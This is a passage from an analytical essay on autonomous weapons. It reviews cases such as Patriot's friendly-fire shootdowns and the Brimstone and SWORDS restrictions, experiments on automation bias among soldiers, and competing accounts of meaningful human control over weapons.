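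American officials accepted some unsupervised weapons. In 1979 the Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CAPTOR had less supervision than LOCAAS would have had with its satellite link, so where a weapon would operate probably mattered more to these decisions than its degree of autonomy.

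### Brimstone and the choice of target

The Royal Air Force (RAF) kept Brimstone, its autonomous British missile for destroying vehicles, and paid for another way to aim it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a mode for targets that the aircrew cannot see. Before launch, someone programs the missile with a search area called a "kill box", and the missile strikes the vehicles it identifies there.

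The Brimstone missile entered service on Tornado aircraft in March 2005. In May 2008 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for an upgraded seeker that would keep a person in the loop and make collateral damage less likely, according to the trade website Army Technology. Aircraft carried the missile over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. The upgraded seeker can follow a laser as well as its own radar, so the missile flies to the vehicle someone is pointing the laser at.

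A likely reason is that a kill box works best where every vehicle in it belongs to the enemy, as might be true of a column of tanks in open desert. In Afghanistan, insurgents drove the same pickups and motorcycles as everyone else, so radar could not distinguish their vehicles from civilian ones.

It is less certain that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan expressly prohibited the self-targeting mode. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), a manufacturer's data sheet, advertises the operator's role as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". That is consistent with a prohibition, but sales material is weak evidence of what British orders contained. The sheet still offers a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the RAF urgently wanted a person to be able to choose the target.

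### SWORDS behind sandbags

The US Army lost confidence in SWORDS, a small ground robot with a machine gun, even though it was not an autonomous weapon. A soldier drove it, chose its targets and fired the gun by remote control. The case shows how little it can take for an army to lose trust in a weapon.

Early in 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 armed robots to Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three arrived, in 2007. *Gun-toting robots* reports that soldiers had orders to keep them in fixed positions and immediately put them behind sandbags, partly because of "involuntary movements".

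Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, later explained that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but he said "everybody lost confidence in it" (*Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, National Defense). Another person told the magazine that the Army might as well put the gun on a tripod if the robot was going to stay in one place.

The manufacturer called reports that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq "an urban legend" and insisted that they were still deployed, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. Both accounts may be largely right, since robots kept behind sandbags are still deployed.

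The Army also had no settled tactics for armed ground robots. Soldiers could not develop any without more robots to train with, and the Army was unlikely to buy more of a robot it distrusted. A restriction like this can last even if engineers fix the original fault, because nobody gains the experience that would justify lifting it.

### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

Crews of the Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, came to trust it faster than the evidence justified. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

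Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that when Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army's initial guidance was for crews not to use its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked lower down, among many more objects that it could misidentify. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, took part in early studies that found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

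During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting them was too fast and complicated for operators to control every step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down, and the Army emerged from the war with great confidence in the system. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be careful, without success.

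By 2002, the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Army had good reason to want a fast mode for ballistic missiles, but its experience with Scuds was poor evidence of how Patriot would behave around many friendly aircraft.

### The British Tornado

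In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. On their screen, the battery's crew saw it apparently coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

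The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

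The crew queried the aircraft's identity using IFF, a system on military aircraft that answers a coded signal with a coded reply. The Tornado's encrypted system had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could also have replied to a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe the unit working alone in this way, not the machine operating without its crew. With a better picture, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with a broken transponder.

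The crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had represented a real missile. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

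*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the aircraft's failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules. British investigators broadly agreed about what the crew did, but they put less emphasis on the aircraft and went further in criticising the procedures.

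### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target without firing at it. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

The new arrangement failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer who supervised several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

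The officer had kept the power to refuse, but did not know or had forgotten which action would give it up. A commander who holds back the radar-hunting weapon by leaving one switch off would run the same risk unless everyone who can reach the switch understands what it does.

Investigators disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, because there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that US Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

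The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then imposed a much tighter restriction, barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Crews launched no more Patriots in that phase of the war. Hawley considers that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, because approval could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

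### What went wrong with Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly destroying every one, and none caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, far outnumbering those nine missiles. Some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to shootdowns.

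The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An officer deciding whether to rely on the automatic mode needs the 18 per cent figure, because it is much closer to how often a decision to fire would be wrong.

The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which crews were not facing. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also criticised the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and the poor links between air-defence units.

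Training was another weakness. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that its officers had become worse at tracking other aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley adds that crews practised rote drills and that the Army moved people on before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

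Better training might not have been enough. The Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence what it did. That design choice, made decades earlier, left commanders in 2003 with crude options such as standby. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to such accidents. This argument complements the explanation based on training, because crews had to supervise the system that earlier decisions had given them.

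CNAS (2026) describes people as "in the loop" in both shootdowns and attributes the problem partly to their poor understanding of the system, so blaming the absence of a human is also too simple. CNAS's description fits the Tornado, where the crew fired. But in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the launcher fired automatically after an order that nobody meant as an order to fire.

The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

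### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces, and can also fire by itself. CSET compares the two to see how much an organisation's habits affect reliance on a machine.

The Navy relied more on people than the Army did. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might well be faulty. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews to trust it.

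CSET treats this mainly as a difference in organisation, but its description of Aegis suggests that design matters too. Sailors can automate individual tasks, such as querying an aircraft's identity or removing false tracks caused by weather, without automating the rest. A service can more easily encourage human judgement if its equipment leaves specific tasks to people.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to CSET, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Work blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented the attack. *Machine Failing* cites the incident as further support for its argument about how the military acquires and develops technology.

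A shootdown that happened after CSET published its comparison weakens the contrast further. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 that had been mistaken for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

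The Navy's investigation described failures much like those of 2003, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was not working, and the data link was unreliable. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent", and not an automatic mode.

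The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including identification software problems that affected other ships. The captain of the *Gettysburg* had the authority to refuse, but much of the information needed to use that authority well was missing or wrong.

### Why people refused

| Weapon | Decision | Who decided | Best-documented ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Retired without combat use | US Navy | None |
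| LOCAAS | Never fielded | Pentagon leaders | Unintended strikes, cost of a data link |
| Brimstone | Gained a mode with a person in the loop | Royal Air Force | Collateral damage |
| SWORDS | Kept in fixed positions | US Army | Distrust after uncommanded movement |
| Patriot, after the Tornado | Launchers on standby | Commanders in the war | Wish to check before firing |
| Patriot, after the F/A-18 | No firing without Air Force approval | US Air Force | Danger to friendly aircraft |

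None of these decisions rested on a finding that a weapon was unlawful. The Brimstone decision comes closest to a legal one, because the duty to take precautions requires reducing collateral damage. The RAF may also have had political reasons, since civilian deaths made it harder to win local support in Afghanistan. Work cites LOCAAS as proof that the US military will give up weapons that might not comply with the law of war "or are judged to be too risky". The reasons he gives for dropping it fit the second description better.

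The Air Force imposed the strictest limit when it took away Patriot's authority to fire because friendly aircraft had been lost. Earlier warnings and near misses had changed very little. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians, so killing a friendly pilot by mistake does not normally violate them. A military that refuses weapons mainly to avoid hitting its own side may be less careful where only civilians are at risk.

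The military's trust in a weapon often did not match the weapon's reliability. LOCAAS passed an important test, but the Air Force remained unconvinced. The Army lost confidence in SWORDS even though it never fired a shot by mistake, and trusted Patriot for more than a decade despite near misses. These cases, like experiments on over-trust, give little reason to assume that an officer's confidence in a weapon reflects its error rate.

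Price and military effectiveness could both affect whether a weapon was adopted or restricted. The price of a data link counted against LOCAAS, whereas the RAF was willing to pay for a better seeker for Brimstone because it already owned the missile and needed it for a war. In 2003, the Air Force restricted Patriot units even though this left them less able to stop ballistic missiles.

The motives are hard to separate. American officials use "unintended engagement" for strikes on both civilians and friendly forces, so it is unclear from the term which they feared more. A programme's leaders may also find it easier to cite safety than a shortage of money.

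Six decisions by two allied militaries, most of them made between 2003 and 2009, cannot show how often anyone refuses an autonomous weapon. They also don't include a decision like the one facing the commander in the valley, since none involves a commander who studied the ground, concluded that a strike might be unlawful, and decided not to launch an autonomous weapon. That may happen regularly. A commander who simply chooses another weapon has little reason to write a report about it, and any entry in the mission log is probably secret.

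## What experiments and surveys show about decisions to rely on or refuse a machine

Researchers cannot read secret mission logs, so they give soldiers invented targets, vary the advice they get and record what they do. Teams have done this with Israeli military personnel and American and Australian cadets. The participants followed machines less readily than many legal scholars expected. But they judged single targets or single pieces of advice, not whether to send an autonomous weapon on a mission.

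### Two ways of getting it wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine would do better. Psychologists first used "algorithm aversion" for people who stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but most of the military experiments use the term more broadly.

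Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. In the valley, an operator might let the radar hunter dive into a bus because the display labels the bus a radar truck. The operator might also see refugees on the road but leave the weapon circling because no warning has appeared. Before launch, the commander could make a similar mistake by accepting the manufacturer's error rate without asking which trucks the testers used.

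A commander who saw an autonomous weapon mistake a tractor for a radar in an exercise might become averse to it and refuse to use it again. If the commander shells a hillside instead, more civilians may die.

Fear of blame could push a commander to refuse a machine or to rely on it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This could make withholding a weapon feel safer than launching it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe an opposite pressure, moral buffering, in which people follow a machine partly because it lets them share the guilt if things go wrong.

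A high rate of refusal does not show good judgement. Suppose two officers each review ten missions they should refuse and ten they should approve. Both refuse nine of the bad missions, but the first also refuses two of the good ones and the second refuses nine. The second officer is just as good at preventing unlawful strikes but cannot tell the two kinds of mission apart. An experimenter can detect this only by knowing the right answer in each case, and not all of the studies were designed to have one.

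### Soldiers who trusted people more than machines

Legal writers have mostly worried about automation bias. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) calls it a well-documented tendency, especially in high-pressure situations such as targeting. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, also expects it to increase under the stress of war. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars often make this claim about targeting without evidence from targeting.

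Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the claim in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either human officers or the machine.

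Participants in a study Shereshevsky describes approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

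These soldiers did not favour the machine over a human source. They were more cautious about the machine, which was not necessarily a mistake, since they may have had good reason to think it less reliable. Comparing the two sources could also fail to identify soldiers who accept intelligence too readily from both.

The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which would help a commander. But if an explanation makes people approve more strikes, it helps only if those strikes should be approved. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poor explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

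According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, participants approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or had conservative politics, none of which has to do with the quality of the intelligence. If that summary is accurate, two commanders with the same test report and legal advice might still differ in how readily they refuse.

Dobos and colleagues found that the machine made no detectable difference in an experiment with 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, almost half of whom had taken a course in military ethics. Each cadet watched video clips and played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol. In each clip, a stranger appeared, carrying for example a rifle, a camera or a phone, and the cadet had about 20 seconds to shoot or hold fire. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent,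 so each clip had a correct answer.

Some clips had correct or incorrect labels on the screen, like those that object-recognition software produces. The cadets' decisions were not noticeably better with correct labels or worse with incorrect ones. Each cadet watched 12 clips, for 972 decisions in all, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

The researchers think the cadets trusted their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The commander in the valley has no such view. The radar hunter is useful because nobody knows where the radars are, so the commander has much less to weigh against what the machine detects.

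### When the advice is wrong

Kahn and colleagues tested what people do when a machine gives bad advice. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, in exchange for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier experiment in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

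Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

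In the easier rounds with an algorithm, civilians switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0 per cent of the time and cadets 3.9 per cent. These percentages are calculated over all such rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups predicts that 18.2 per cent of civilians and 8.3 per cent of cadets would follow it.

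The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for this. But the civilians took part three years earlier, and people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the cadets' training may not be the cause. The evidence supports little more than what Horowitz told Defense One (2026), that the study suggests training against automation bias "could be effective".

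The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time and civilians 45.1 per cent. This looks like strong algorithm aversion, but the figure is hard to interpret. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect from *all* the easier rounds with an algorithm:

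236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

The algorithm should have been right in about half of the 516, or 258. The cadets supposedly rejected correct advice in 229 of those, or 89 per cent. That is hard to believe unless the count includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the machine from confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

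### What makes people rely on a machine

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when testing was described as unfinished (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a description unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. A commander who hears in a briefing that the radar hunter was "extensively tested" could make the same mistake, unless somebody asks how many trials were run and under what conditions.

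Reliance on AI also varies with people's experience of it, but does not rise steadily as experience increases. The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When an algorithm gave the advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

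Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, an officer who has just finished a short course on AI might be more willing to approve the radar hunter than one who has never taken a course or one who has worked with such systems for years. But the results at the top of the scale come from few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer is not necessarily an error, either. In the later comparison with West Point, a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

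Confidence in their own ability made people rely less on the machine. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Commanders rarely get such quick feedback, and one who withholds the radar hunter may never learn whether it would have hit the radars or a bus.

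The evidence on time pressure is weaker than often claimed. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds gave people less time, but they also showed a more obscured aircraft and always came last, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to time pressure. Having seven seconds to decide is also closer to a Patriot crew's situation than to that of a commander with an afternoon to plan.

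A machine's good record can make people careless. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched the radar hunter choose correctly fifty times may be slow to notice when it selects a bus as a target.

None of these experiments varied what a participant's colleagues or commanding officer thought of the machine, which is a serious gap because soldiers do not decide alone. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) refers to research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and expects the effect to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the norms. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its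 accuracy warrants. Someone who followed such a procedure might show no automation bias in a laboratory and still approve a bad strike.

### What officers say they would trust

Some researchers have asked more directly about autonomy in weapons. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

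| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of none to two | −0.31 |

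Civilian deaths had the largest effect, more than three times that of full autonomy. Officers especially distrusted full autonomy when the purpose was a strike. But they trusted manually operated systems less than those in which people and machines shared control. It made no real difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had adopted it.

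On average, officers scored fully autonomous systems at 0.59 and those with shared control at 0.68, both above the middle of the scale. Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but these averages suggest milder scepticism.

One officer commented that strike systems with no human to hold accountable should have "precision above 95 percent." The radar hunter in the earlier worked example would have met that standard despite frequently striking civilian trucks. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers, but the proportionality rule sets no fixed ratio between civilian casualties and soldiers saved.

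The survey's descriptions also told officers how many civilians had died. A commander deciding whether to launch has only an estimate, and much of the difficulty is in knowing how much to trust it. The survey is therefore better evidence of which outcomes officers care about than of how they would judge uncertain information before a launch.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, and considers this a serious problem. An officer might do so because a superior wants the weapon used or because the alternatives look worse. If this is common, surveys of trust will overstate how often officers would refuse.

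Earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers are even less useful for this purpose. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes them as more descriptive than experimental, so they record soldiers' attitudes to AI but do not show which features of a system cause those attitudes.

### Laboratory caution and real over-trust

The experiments seem to contradict the history of Patriot, whose crews trusted its classifications too much. The organisation around the crew may explain the difference. The Army had taught Patriot crews to rely on the system, whereas the Israeli participants were new to the replica and had not spent years being taught to trust it, and the Australian cadets were not ordered to follow the labels.

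Kahn and colleagues treat the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected the Aegis system's correct identification. The crew may equally have misread the information under stress.

The Army's loss of confidence in SWORDS looks more like aversion in the original sense, because it followed a visible malfunction. But the Army may not have overreacted, since soldiers have good reason to keep an armed robot behind sandbags after its turret moves without a command, until someone can explain the movement.

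The war in Gaza is the most disputed comparison. A reader on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about reports that some Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a system for identifying suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wonders whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the Israeli military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If they are right, the people who set the confidence threshold made the important decision, and an experiment on individual approvals would not measure it.

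The volume of targets may also affect decisions. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds a hundred targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. Someone who examines one strike carefully in an experiment may not examine the fiftieth of the day as carefully. Laboratory participants also do not face pressure from soldiers under fire who need the strike, or from a superior demanding to know why it has not happened.

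### Testing the decision to withhold

None of these studies tests the decision to withhold an autonomous weapon from a mission. A study that did would need officers who plan attacks. Each would receive a mission file like the one for the valley, with a map, an order, a test report, an estimate of civilian traffic and a list of other available weapons. They could launch the weapon as proposed, restrict it, choose another weapon, withhold it or take time to get more information. A study in which they could only approve or reject a single target would leave out most of these choices.

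The researchers would have to decide beforehand which files called for a refusal. They could simulate the weapon thousands of times in each valley to find how often it would strike civilians, and ask a panel of military lawyers whether the attack would be lawful. The researchers should separately analyse any files on which the lawyers disagreed, as the ICRC and Wood might about the town. They could then count both wrongful launches and needless refusals.

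To isolate attitudes to autonomy, half of the officers could read about an autonomous weapon and half about a missile guided by a person, with identical error rates and expected harm. If officers approved the autonomous weapon more often than the missile in files that called for refusal, that would suggest automation bias. If they refused it more often in files that called for approval, that would suggest aversion.

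The researchers could also vary, independently of one another:

- whether the test report covers 300 trials or 3,000, and whether the terrain matches the valley
- whether the officer has ten minutes or two hours
- whether a senior officer has praised the weapon, criticised it or said nothing
- whether the officer has seen the weapon make a mistake in an earlier exercise

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30 per cent of officers wrongly launch when their superior says nothing and 45 per cent when the superior praises the weapon. With one file per officer, the researchers would need about 160 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fewer officers would be needed if each received several files, but they might then guess what the study was about.

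A staff college could run the test inside a normal planning exercise, where a real colonel gives the orders and the students' grades are at stake. That would reproduce some of the pressure to agree, though not the danger. In an actual war, an armed force could record each time a commander considered using an autonomous weapon and declined, along with the information available at the time. Analysts could later run drone footage from that day through the weapon's software to estimate what the weapon would have struck.

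## Whether the power to refuse a weapon is meaningful human control

If a staff college ran such an experiment and its officers refused every mission they should have refused, this would show that they make good decisions before a launch, but not that they control the weapons they approve. Whether they do depends on what control means, and lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have proposed several accounts of it.

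### The case for control before launch

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Beyond the Ban*, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last person who can press a button. In a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, she examines designers, commanders and operators in turn. In her summary for Just Security, she describes control as a series of judgements made by all three. For example, a designer decides whether the radar hunter's display shows the operator how uncertain a match is, and a commander decides where the weapon may search.

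Trabucco argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of the three. The weapon may act faster than they can follow, or circle for so long that their attention drifts. Limits set during planning can therefore achieve more than a last-minute intervention. A commander who excludes the town from the search area protects its residents even if the operator is tired.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's study of targeting, reproduced by Digital Watch, compares targeting to an iceberg, with the weapon's deployment as the visible tip and political, strategic, operational and tactical decisions beneath it. By the time anyone launches the radar hunter, people have already decided that the aircraft must cross the valley and which air defences stand in the way. The study leaves out self-defence and sudden encounters, in which people may have made few earlier decisions about the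 target.

In 2018 the ICRC published a guest post on its blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, with a disclaimer that such posts do not represent its position. The post argues that because people wrote an autonomous weapon's software, choosing that weapon over a manually operated one replaces a decision someone makes live with a decision process that people defined earlier. On this view the software is a means of human control, even if nobody can intervene during the flight.

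Miller, a US Army lawyer, notes in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that commanders do not control every pull of a trigger, yet the law holds them responsible for how their forces fight. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command already requires. Under this definition, commanders must be able to understand the weapon and explain it to their troops, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected.

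Miller imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Far from towns, limits on where and when it operates might be enough. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to program no-fire areas around hospitals and crowded districts. If these measures were not enough, a person would have to approve or supervise the strikes.

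Together these arguments make a strong case that the power to refuse a weapon is meaningful human control. A commander who knows both the weapon and the valley decides whether to launch it and on what terms. The power to refuse makes those terms binding, because the commander can keep the radar hunter on its launcher unless its search is limited to twenty minutes over the uninhabited end of the valley.

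But none of these writers claims that the option to refuse is enough. In the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, Trabucco explicitly declines to say that the stages of a weapon's life together amount to meaningful control. They might not if, for example, the designer guessed which signals were military, the commander trusted the designer and the operator trusted the commander. All three would have made a judgement without knowing what the weapon would hit.

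The guest post has the same weakness, but more severely. It shows that the weapon's behaviour comes from people, but the programmer who stored the radar pattern three years ago had never heard of the valley. Readers asked how anyone could control what a learning system would learn, and what was meaningful about control that works only if everything goes to plan. The author replied that developers would have to constrain the learning in advance, and that one should judge the combined effect of the software, any live instructions and every other measure. This is sensible, but it implies that human-written software does not guarantee meaningful control.

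### The case for control over each attack

Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", set out its reasoning in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks. The paper starts from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, does not have substantive control.

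The campaign group Article 36 worries mainly that autonomy will stretch the legal idea of an attack. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, so the group does not demand a separate decision for every shot. But if one launch can cover a valley for an evening, a later one might cover a province for a week, and the commander would still make only one legal assessment. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the less the commander can take account of any particular road or house. Article 36 therefore wants a new human judgement before a weapon moves from one attack to the next.

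Trabucco criticises an earlier (2013) version of the group's proposal, which required adequate information, a positive action by an operator to start the attack, and accountability. She argues that the law already requires the information, that the operator's action would give up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. Her point about speed identifies a disadvantage of human control, though, and she accepts that a person who authorises each attack has that control. Accountability may also matter earlier than she allows, since an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to set tighter limits.

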